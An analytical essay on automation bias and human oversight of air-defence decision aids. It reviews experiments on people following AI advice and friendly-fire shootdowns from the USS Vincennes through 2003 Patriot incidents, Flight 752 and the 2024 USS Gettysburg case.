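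If an aid is nearly always right and the radio needs answering, it is usually sensible to answer the radio instead of checking the aid, so it is a little unfair to treat approving without checking as a moral failing. But people settle into this habit while the aid is working well and may keep it when the aid gets worse. Degraded communications can increase the crew's workload and make the aid worse at the same time. The crew must restore the network and pass by voice what the datalink used to carry, while the aid has less information to work with.

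Knowing a system doesn't necessarily prevent complacency. Kahn and colleagues describe how Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tested the company's driver-assistance system in 2016 and became so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls, which he said was "not a recommended use".

Attention also fades when there is too little to do. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed targets late in a watch. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its rare jumps of twice the usual distance. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this the *vigilance decrement*. Unlike the low-prevalence effect, it depends on how long people have been watching, so shorter watches should help.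 Some extra activity may also help, but it would make matters worse for an overloaded crew.

Loss of skill develops more slowly. Lisanne Bainbridge, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), pointed out that automation takes away the practice that keeps operators competent, but they are still needed when something abnormal happens and the job takes more skill than usual. A Patriot crew that always leaves identification on automatic gets little practice in identifying aircraft manually. People may not notice the loss until the automatic mode fails, but it can affect approvals long before then, because an operator who can no longer work out an answer has nothing to check the aid's answer against.

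### Identifying an aircraft in ten seconds

In the largest experiment with a military task, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), 9,000 members of the public decided whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or to an enemy. The participants were adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds in which the aircraft's markings were partly or completely hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, either an AI or a human analyst then made a recommendation, and the person could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training.

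People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Advice that is right half the time will contradict about half of all first answers, so they probably switched in nearly half of the disagreements. They changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds with AI advice. The harder rounds always came last, though, so tiredness or habit may have contributed. Describing the AI as well tested raised the rate of changed answers by less than 2 points.

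Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on how much people knew about AI. With other characteristics held constant, the estimated chance of switching to the AI's answer was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

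That may be right, but switching isn't the same as bias. On average, participants got only 2.65 of the 5 practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice, and even someone who switches only when the advice is right counts as switching. The results for people who did badly in practice are more telling. Among those who also knew little about AI, only about half of the switches that counted were from a wrong answer to a right one, and the rest were from right to wrong, so they could hardly tell good advice from bad. The share of switches from wrong to right rose to nearly 70% among those who knew most about AI.

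Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for military personnel on this task. This is hard to accept for trained operators, who ought to do much better than 53% with clear pictures and plenty of time. The experiment is more informative about operators whose skill has faded or whose sensors now provide little information. Participants with perfect practice scores switched to the AI's answer 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got every practice round wrong. Competence seems to protect people somewhat from bad advice, although it may also make them ignore good advice. Later experiments have also varied the aid's reliability, which matters more when sensors fail.

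### When two are worse than one

The usual argument for keeping a person in the process is that people and machines make different mistakes, so each can correct the other. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested this in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses appeared in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to go better.

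Combining people and AI helped when the people were better than the AI, and hurt when the AI was better. One plausible reason is that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong. This is a problem for military planners, who buy decision aids for the tasks that machines do better and then rely on people to catch the remaining mistakes.

The meta-analysis measured average performance, but a safeguard could be worth having even if it lowers the average. A commander might accept slower or less accurate engagements in exchange for never shooting down an airliner. That tradeoff makes sense only if the person prevents that particular error, and in the most famous accident of this kind, the people involved introduced it.

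### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled passenger flight to Dubai, killing some 290 people. The ship had Aegis, the US Navy's most advanced air-defence system. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered. The tapes show an airliner that climbed steadily, stayed inside its air corridor and answered identification (IFF) queries with a civilian code, but key members of the crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them.

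The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield where Iran had recently moved F-14s. About three minutes into the flight, an operator's IFF console briefly showed a military reply that the crew associated with those fighters. The operator had probably left the query pointed at the airfield. It didn't follow the airliner automatically, so an aircraft on the ground may have answered. The reply never appeared again, but the operator had announced an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the ship's combat information centre disputed the label.

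The captain, William Rogers, had told his superiors that he intended to fire when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles. He held off at that point because the ship had detected none of the electronic emissions that might be expected from an attacking fighter. When the aircraft was somewhere between 15 and 12 miles away, a petty officer began reporting over the internal voice circuit that it was descending. His own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's air-warfare adviser had the same information on his console but passed the report on without checking it. He said of the people reporting to him, "I had no reason to doubt them." Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and a large display that could not show height in real time, a weakness that later display research tried to address. He had less than a minute to decide, and the missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet.

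A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist attributed the false reports to stress, fatigue and *scenario fulfillment*, in which someone convinced of a story may reject information that contradicts it. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's historical command, gives another explanation. When Rogers asked for an update on track 4474, the computer had already matched the airliner to a different number and given 4474 to a US Navy jet far away. The answer was "descending" because the jet was descending towards its carrier.

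These explanations are compatible. The change of number could explain a mistaken report, and conviction could explain why nobody compared it with the airliner's own data. The radar measured the height correctly, but the track-numbering system made it easy to ask about the wrong aircraft. If Cox is right, then, the usual lesson that the machine was right and the people were wrong needs some qualification. Kahn and colleagues cite Aegis as a case of harmful bias *against* automation, but that doesn't quite fit the Vincennes either. The investigation describes people who relied on one another's word instead of reading the console, and nothing suggests that they distrusted the radar.

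Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. He pointed out that the aircraft was approaching, had ignored repeated warnings, and could still have descended far enough from its true height to attack. He also thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label, because the ship would still have classed the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile".

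The actions of David Carlson, captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, provide some evidence against Crowe's view. According to Cox, Carlson heard the same F-14 identification but checked it. He aimed his missile radar at the aircraft, which should have made a fighter react, but the aircraft didn't. He also detected no fighter emissions and saw that the aircraft was climbing steadily, so he concluded that it was an airliner. The comparison is a little unfair to Rogers, because Carlson wasn't in the middle of a gun battle, but it shows that a person could reach the right answer from the available facts. Carlson never passed on his conclusion because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its Aegis radar, had better information than he did.

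The claim that human review adds safety often relies on simple arithmetic. If an aid is wrong once in 100 times and a reviewer catches a third of its errors, fewer errors remain. This leaves out the errors that the reviewer adds. Let *e* be the aid's error rate, *c* the reviewer's catch rate, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer turns into wrong decisions. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

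*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

If the aid is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers catch 35% of its errors, as Skitka's students did, they must spoil fewer than about one in 280 correct outputs to correct more outputs than they spoil. If the aid is wrong 10% of the time, the limit is about one in 26. Human review can therefore help more when jamming or a lost sensor makes the aid worse, provided that the same problem doesn't lower reviewers' catch rate or make them spoil more correct outputs. The formula counts every error equally, which a commander would not do.

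Aegis measured the aircraft's height and speed correctly, but those measurements were not enough to decide whether to fire. Crowe noted that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. An automatic rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and ignored warnings would also have destroyed Flight 655, so the case does not show that Aegis should have decided alone.

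Adding more people to the Vincennes's chain of command might not have helped either, because a second opinion is worth much less when it comes from someone listening to the same voice circuit. Rogers relied on his adviser, who relied on the petty officer. Three other people on watch supported the report of a descent, but the investigators couldn't establish that they had reached that conclusion independently.

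## What happened when air-defence crews were cut off from headquarters?

On the Vincennes, a false report spread because the crew were all listening to one another. Fifteen years later, a US Army Patriot crew in Kuwait with almost no outside contact shot down a friendly aircraft. Ten days after that, another Patriot crew shot down a friendly aircraft while in contact with its headquarters.

Both shootdowns happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed them in a classified report and published a short summary. Patriot was used in that war to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft, though crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending,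 and the Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over or near some 60 Patriot fire units. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every ballistic missile engaged, even a tiny chance of mistaking an aircraft for a missile was likely to cause an accident eventually.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado, the second of a pair returning from Iraq, had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF Board of Inquiry, is the fullest public account of what followed.

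The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed a Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at it. The software had compared the jet's flight path and other characteristics with criteria for such missiles. Its programmers had based these criteria on the many types in use worldwide, not just those Iraq was thought to have, and the descending jet met them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, received no answer and fired. The Patriot missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

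The IFF query was only partly an independent check, because a missing IFF reply was already among the software's criteria for a hostile missile. The crew was repeating a test that the Tornado had already failed. Repeating the query can help if noise blocked the first reply, but here the Tornado's own equipment was faulty, probably because of a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The ground crew had tested the equipment before engine start and the navigator had checked the switches, yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission.

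All coalition aircraft used a second, unencrypted form of IFF called Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, but the battery wasn't completely cut off. It had a radio relay to a nearby battery, which had voice and data links to battalion headquarters. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, describes the relay as voice only. So the crew could have asked the nearby battery to check a track with the battalion, but it couldn't see the battalion's picture of the airspace. The published summary doesn't say whether anyone tried to ask.

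The inquiry thought that better knowledge of the surrounding airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly. According to The Cove, the other Tornado's IFF was working, so a crew with full data links could have noticed that the supposed missile was travelling with a friendly jet towards a friendly air base. The inquiry also believed that the missing links might have made it harder for the battery to obtain the Mode 1 codes. If so, the crew had already lost a source of evidence before the Tornado appeared on their screen, and they could not have seen from the screen that it was missing.

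Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The inquiry gives about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds, but as an example of decisions about ballistic missiles, and this crew's screen did not show a ballistic missile. The Cove gives three minutes from the software's classification to the destruction of the aircraft, which would include the interceptor's flight and is compatible with about a minute to decide. The inquiry's figure seems the safest because its members had witness statements from both countries and exchanged information with the US Army's investigators.

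The battery's mode is less certain. The UK summary says that the crew launched the missile but does not name the mode. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of slides by an MIT student, describes the shootdowns as "believed to be" in automatic mode, and the Defense Science Board calls Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic". The crew had a minute to act. If the battery was in automatic mode, it would have fired on the Tornado unless they stopped it, whereas in semi-automatic mode it would have fired only if they approved.

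US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the war, found no negligence. It concluded that the crew had followed its rules and attributed the misidentification to the transponder, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, which fits the evidence better. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) had repeated a claim that the Tornado failed to return through the zone cleared for friendly aircraft. But the inquiry found that the Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights, and that whoever wrote them hadn't taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.

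### An F-16 fires on a Patriot

The next day, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired a missile that homed in on the radar and damaged it. Nobody was hurt, according to Central Command's first account, reported in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*.

This time the pilot misread friendly equipment. The pilot knew that a ground radar was tracking the jet, and Patriots had just shot down a Tornado. In Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, an F-16 pilot complains that Patriots had regularly been locking on to them and adds that the damaged Patriot could at least no longer do so. False warnings on the ground were making pilots treat Patriots as a threat, and a Patriot crew under attack from its own side has even less reason to wait before firing.

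It is unclear how much the Patriot crew was overseeing at the time. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reports that the soldiers had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, no operator was there to refuse anything. The report is only a brief news item, however, which makes it weak evidence.

### Three posts and one missile that didn't exist

After the Tornado shootdown, some Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to "ready". According to Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, commanders apparently wanted a second look before firing. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's study of why its crews had failed to catch these errors.

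Just after midnight on 2 April, Navy Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk from the area of Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's account of what happened next. A Patriot battery identified White's aircraft as an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same identification and concluded that the missile was heading towards the battery itself. Each report made the other units more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed White.

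The reporter Robert Riggs, who had been embedded with this battalion before the invasion, later talked to unnamed soldiers and described what they saw in *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004). The screen in Echo Battery showed a ballistic missile launched from Iraq and predicted to hit Echo's own position. It also indicated that several batteries were tracking the object, which looked unlike any of the false missiles the crew had seen before. The operators could have pressed a tab to see whether it was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone did.

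Hawley explains why they left so soon. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters had ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so returning a launcher to ready allowed the system to fire at once. The officer either didn't know this or forgot it. Riggs's sources describe the same order and the same result. Keeping launchers on standby had given commanders a second chance to check before firing, but taking them off standby in effect gave the order to fire.

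Sources disagree about where the missile on the screens came from. According to Central Command, operators mistook a real aircraft for a missile. In 2017 Hawley instead described a false track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference between radars. In this version, the interceptor flew towards an empty point in the sky, switched on its seeker and found the F/A-18. Hawley's 2007 report had described the aircraft as misclassified, so the explanation seems to have changed. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, which would make the question hard to settle now. The Defense Science Board also says that the data on these incidents were often insufficient to establish the exact causes.

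In both versions, several posts shared the error. Unlike the Tornado crew, they were in contact with one another, and this made them more certain of their mistaken belief.

How far they should have trusted the agreement depends on whether the reports were independent. Suppose that after the first report the odds are 1 to 100 that the missile is real, and that a second battery would always detect a real one. If the first report is false, let *q* be the chance that the second battery reports a missile anyway. The second report then changes the odds as follows:

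new odds = old odds × (1 / *q*)

If false tracks arise independently and rarely, *q* might be one in 1,000, and the odds rise to 10 to 1 in favour of a real missile. If the same interference affects both radars, or one battery's track influences the other's, *q* might be 80%, and the odds rise only to 1 to 80. These numbers are invented. The crews in Echo and at headquarters could not tell which *q* applied to them, because their screens showed that several batteries agreed but not whether the agreement had a common source.

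Some soldiers had reason to be suspicious. Riggs's team had seen false missiles appear on the battalion's screens in Kuwait before the invasion, and once an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at the crew not to shoot. According to an internal Army report, a battery in Jordan had encountered the same problem earlier, but nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Raytheon's trainer on site couldn't make the system reproduce the false tracks, so crews couldn't practise recognising them.

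### Hawley's diagnosis

Hawley's best-known conclusion is that an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Supervising a machine means being ready to depart from its recommendations. A crew that has learned only the steps for carrying them out has no basis for doing so, and the outcome is the same as if the crew weren't there.

He traces the problem back well before 2003. A contractor's engineer once told him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a US defence against nuclear missiles briefly deployed in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where there would be little friendly traffic to hit. Patriot works lower down, among friendly and civilian aircraft. Its automatic mode was mostly all-or-nothing, and operators had few chances to influence an engagement once it had begun.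 When the Army first fielded Patriot, its guidance was not to use this mode. The Army came to rely on the mode after Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, where engagements were too quick for people to control directly.

Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. In his 2007 report, Hawley says that developers didn't fully correct this and that crews' training didn't cover it. Soldiers still believed that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The Army's board of inquiry criticised their training as "rote drills", and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Crews did roughly what they had learned to do, which was to react quickly and trust the system without question.

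This goes further than the automation bias of Skitka's students, who knew their aid could be wrong, whereas the Patriot crews' whole organisation told them theirs was reliable.

Hawley has unusual standing to make this argument because he first made it in 1992, in the first version of his paper on automation in air defence. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. This supports his argument, but less strongly than it seems to. With tens of thousands of flights passing dozens of batteries, many theories would have predicted an accident of some kind, including the theory that only the IFF equipment was at fault.

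The Army's board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who gave the "ready" order, because it believed there was enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging with hindsight. Central Command eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### What does 18% measure?

Hawley reported in 2007 that two out of 11 Patriot engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft, and called that share "unacceptable". Hawley's 2011 Armed Forces Journal article, *Not by widgets alone*, repeats the figure, which people often cite as if it were the system's error rate.

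Two of the 11 targets that US Patriot units engaged were friendly aircraft, or about 18%. This share measures only how often the target was friendly when the units fired, and 11 engagements are too few to estimate it precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%, and it assumes the engagements were independent, although the Army changed its practice between the two accidents. The share also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 90 ballistic missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two accidents would have been about 2% of engagements. Across the 41,000 sorties, Patriot shot down about one friendly flight in 20,000.

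The 18% figure also doesn't show how often crews caught wrong recommendations, because that would require knowing how many they refused. Riggs writes that there were hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. If there were 200, and each led to a wrong recommendation to fire, two shootdowns would mean that crews caught 99% of them. That estimate is surely too high, because many of the false tracks probably never became recommendations. They looked wrong at once, vanished, or weren't heading for anything the battery was defending. Still, the crews may have been better at refusing bad recommendations than the two famous failures suggest. Nobody seems to have published the figures needed to find out.

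### Training, software or isolation?

Riggs's unnamed sources also describe two crews that held fire. About 100 miles south of Echo, Alpha Battery's screen changed its label for White's companion aircraft from unknown object to ballistic missile. Alpha's officers had orders to launch, but they had more time than Echo and waited to look at the flight data. The next day, Echo's own screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once, which were probably friendly aircraft. The battery had lost contact with headquarters and had the authority to fire in that situation, but its commanders did not fire because they no longer trusted the system.

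| Crew | Contact with headquarters | Time to decide | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado battery, 23 March | Radio relay through a neighbour | About a minute | Fired |
| Echo, 2 April | Working, and headquarters confirmed the missile | Seconds | Brought launchers to ready; system fired |
| Alpha, 2 April | Orders to launch got through | Longer than Echo | Held fire |
| Echo, 3 April | Lost | Not reported | Held fire |

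Four cases can't establish much, especially when two rest on anonymous sources, but they do count against the idea that isolation by itself leads crews to shoot, or that contact prevents it. The comparison between Echo's two nights is the most interesting, because the same battery had far less contact on the second night and made the better decision. Its training can hardly have changed in a day, but the crew's opinion of its equipment had, and the crew may also have learned what had happened to White. The 15 simultaneous missiles may also have looked absurd, whereas a single track had looked normal.

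The Tornado inquiry was firm that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the false classification and the engagement. It thought the software's criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat, which could also have prevented the false classification. It said that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Its claim about communications was weaker: better communications would have made the crew "more likely" to recognise a friendly aircraft.

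There is decent evidence that isolation contributed, by removing a chance to correct an error that had other causes. The evidence about the faulty transponder and the criteria is stronger.

The effect of training is harder to separate from the other causes. A copy of a 2004 press report in the AI Incident Database calls the crew that shot down the Tornado inexperienced, while the UK summary says that it was fully trained. Both can be true if the training was complete by the Army's standards and those standards were poor, as Hawley argues. The inquiry noted that the crew had practised recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. But better training would have helped only if there was something for the crew to notice. The crew could have questioned the Tornado's flight path or waited, but no display would have shown that the aircraft's transponder had lost power. The crew that shot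 down the F/A-18 could have seen its speed data by pressing one button. Training to press that button first might have saved White, provided that the launchers had stayed on standby for long enough.

The Army's early paperwork was cautious about causes. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an information paper, said only that training and interoperability problems "may have been a contributing factor". The Defense Science Board listed poor IFF, weak links between systems, and an operating philosophy that left too much to the software, but didn't rank them. This caution seems right, because all three problems were present throughout the war and no investigation could rerun the engagements with one of them removed.

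A 2006 Army test of new Patriot software comes closer to answering this question. The software was intended to fix many of the faults that the war had exposed, but according to Hawley's 2007 report, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still far too common, as were the conditions that led to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections. The crews' training had also gone badly beforehand. This suggests that new software alone wasn't enough, but because the training and the network both had problems, the test can't show which mattered more.

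Early in March 2026, during the US and Israeli campaign against Iran, friendly fire brought down US jets over Kuwait. All six aircrew ejected safely. Norsk Luftvern's *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges* (2026) describes the same pattern as in 2003, but it was published within days of the shootdown, too early to know what the crews on the ground could see or whom they could ask.

### Flight 752

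On 8 January 2020, Iran's air defences were expecting retaliation for the ballistic missiles Iran had fired a few hours earlier at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran shortly after six in the morning. A Revolutionary Guards air-defence unit fired two missiles at it, killing all 176 people on board.

According to the final report that Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board published in March 2021, the unit had recently moved its mobile launcher and failed to realign the radar correctly with north, which put its bearings off by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore appeared to be approaching Tehran from another direction. The operator reported the track over the communications network, but the message never reached the coordination centre. The unit's procedures did not allow an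 operator who couldn't reach the centre to fire without an order. He launched a missile anyway, less than a minute after detecting the aircraft, and another about half a minute later.

A misaligned radar rotates the whole picture by a fixed angle, which changes every aircraft's bearing and heading but not its distance, height, speed or rate of climb. The aircraft looked like an attacker because the screen showed the wrong direction, but the operator could still have seen that it was climbing, which is odd for a cruise missile nearing its target. A call to the coordination centre might have identified the aircraft, since others knew that an airliner had just taken off. Because the message was lost, neither side could discover that they were reporting the same aircraft in different places.

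Many of the dead were Canadian or travelling to Canada, and a Canadian government forensic team published its own analysis in June 2021. The two reports agree on many points. The Canadian team found no evidence that the shootdown was premeditated or that senior officials had ordered it, and thought the operator had probably acted on his own.

Iran's investigators described a chain of errors in one unit that defeated precautions the authorities had taken in good faith. The Canadian team, however, held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible for creating the danger, because they had controlled their missile units poorly and, above all, had left the airspace open to airliners on a night when they expected an attack. It also objected that Iran had offered little evidence for its account. The claims that bear on oversight, that the radar was misaligned and a message was lost, are plausible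 but come from the state whose forces fired the missiles. Iran never satisfactorily explained why the message failed to get through or why the operator ignored the rule.

### What may a crew do when nobody answers?

Flight 752 suggests that a stricter rule may not solve the problem, because by Iran's account a strict rule already existed. The procedure required the coordination centre's consent, but the launcher could fire without it. The rule therefore depended on the operator to follow it, which he is least likely to do when he believes he is about to be attacked.

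The rules in Iraq were looser. According to The Cove, the battery that shot down the Tornado was under "weapons tight" orders, which allowed it to fire only at targets identified as hostile. The software had supplied that identification, so the order was less restrictive than it sounds. The inquiry also criticised the self-defence rules for anti-radiation missiles as not robust enough to stop a crew from classifying a friendly aircraft as a missile and then legitimately shooting it down. Riggs reports that the battalion that shot down the F/A-18 was on "weapons free" and could launch without approval from above.

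After White's death, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence. Each engagement now needed the Air Force's specific permission, so a crew that got no reply was not allowed to fire. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, since a ballistic missile often arrives before permission can. The new rule was never tested, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles and Patriot didn't launch again in that war.

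The Cove recommends tightening the rules for a battery that is isolated and lacks the wider air picture. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, argued similarly in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that crews' rules should be much more restrictive if they can't tell a missile from an aircraft.

How restrictive depends on what the crew would be risking by waiting. Let *F* be the number of people who die if the crew shoots down a friendly aircraft and *M* the number who die if it lets a real missile through. Counting only lives, and assuming that the interceptor always works, firing is the better choice when the probability that the target is hostile exceeds

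*F* / (*F* + *M*)

Bertuccelli suggests in his slides that missing a ballistic missile could cost thousands of lives, and shooting down a military aircraft fewer than ten. If shooting down the aircraft would kill two people and missing the missile would kill 1,000, a crew should fire even if the chance that the missile is real is only 0.2%. This may partly explain why crews kept using automatic mode when they knew that the radar had problems, a question Bertuccelli raises. For an anti-radiation missile that might kill three soldiers, the threshold rises to 40%. If the target could be either an airliner carrying 176 people or a missile that might kill 100, the threshold is about 64%.

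So one rule for all lost links would be a poor idea. A crew that has lost contact with headquarters might reasonably keep its authority to fire at a ballistic missile heading for a city, but lose it for anything that could be an airliner. These rules would depend on how the software classified the target, however, and in 2003 it showed both the Tornado and the F/A-18 as missiles. That classification would have determined which rule applied as well as what the crew targeted.

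## What does partial sensor loss do to an operator's judgment?

On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was guarding the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser had its own radar, a datalink, voice circuits to the rest of the force and a radar plane overhead, so it was much better connected than the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado. It still fired at two of the Truman's jets and destroyed one. Several of the ship's sources of information were working badly at the same time, and the people on watch did not know about all the faults.

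### The night of the shootdown

The cruiser Gettysburg commanded air defence for the carrier Truman and the ships that sailed with it, but had little recent practice at doing this with the group. The Navy's investigators, whose report came out in December 2025, found that the cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a group exercise planned for ten days had lasted two because the Navy was short of refuelling ships.

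That evening the carrier launched air strikes on the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships in the area for about a year. The Gettysburg's crew took no part in planning the strikes. Its watch team did not know when the jets would leave, how they would return, or how the Houthis might respond.

Air Force Times gives the fullest timeline, in Greenwich time. The strikes began at about 5 p.m. The Link 16 datalink failed at about 6 p.m. and came back just after 9 p.m. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The reassignment surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern. The crew had good reason to expect missiles, since the group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to a US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet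 Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

While the jets were returning, a new watch took over in the cruiser's combat information center. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators were unaware of a malfunction in the ship's IFF system. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser's helicopter was also landing and that the ship had to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before it fired. The E-2D Hawkeye radar plane overhead was having trouble with its own radar. Some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on the Gettysburg came to believe that all the friendly aircraft had landed. Two F/A-18 Super Hornets still in the air appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown".

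The watch team mistook the jets for cruise missiles. At about 11:25 p.m. the Gettysburg launched an SM-2 surface-to-air missile at the nearer jet, which had been refuelling other aircraft. The jet's two crew members first thought the missile was chasing a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected, and the missile hit the jet. About a minute later the cruiser fired at a second Super Hornet, which had recently taken fuel from the first. The pilot lit the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

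The staff on the carrier had signs that something was wrong almost at once. The strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a cruise missile, and someone said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." But the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. TWZ adds that the cruiser's crew either did not hear calls to cease fire or ignored them.

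Both launches came within about the first minute of the five-minute silence, so the rest of the silence caused neither of them, though it left the third jet in danger. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigators thought the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot. He had the authority, but he would have had roughly a minute to learn of the first shot, recognise the mistake and get an order through to the cruiser, on a night when messages were going astray.

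### Faulty equipment and human error

A Super Hornet can automatically identify itself as friendly by answering IFF queries and by broadcasting its position and identity over Link 16. Both methods were unreliable on the Gettysburg.

Investigators quoted by TWZ described three problems with the IFF system. Old replies stayed on the display, replies in Mode 5 (the encrypted successor to Mode 4) did not always appear, and replies failed to match up with tracks from the network through which ships share radar data. A jet could therefore reply correctly without the operator seeing it, or the operator could see a reply that wasn't attached to any aircraft.

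Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that the ship had deficiencies in both its IFF equipment and the system for these Link 16 position reports. Without them, the team had to rely mainly on an aircraft's movements on radar. A jet returning to a carrier flies towards the ships and descends, and an anti-ship missile may do the same.

| Source of evidence | Trouble that night | What the watch knew |
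|---|---|---|
| IFF | Intermittent faults in showing replies and matching them to tracks | Did not know of the fault |
| Link 16 | Down for about three hours and back for more than two before the shots, with a fault in friendly aircraft's position reports | Believed it was working |
| The cruiser's radar | Reduced coverage while a helicopter landed | Not reported |
| The E-2D's radar | Malfunctioned | Not reported |
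| The plan for the jets' return | Poorly understood on board | Believed all the jets had landed |

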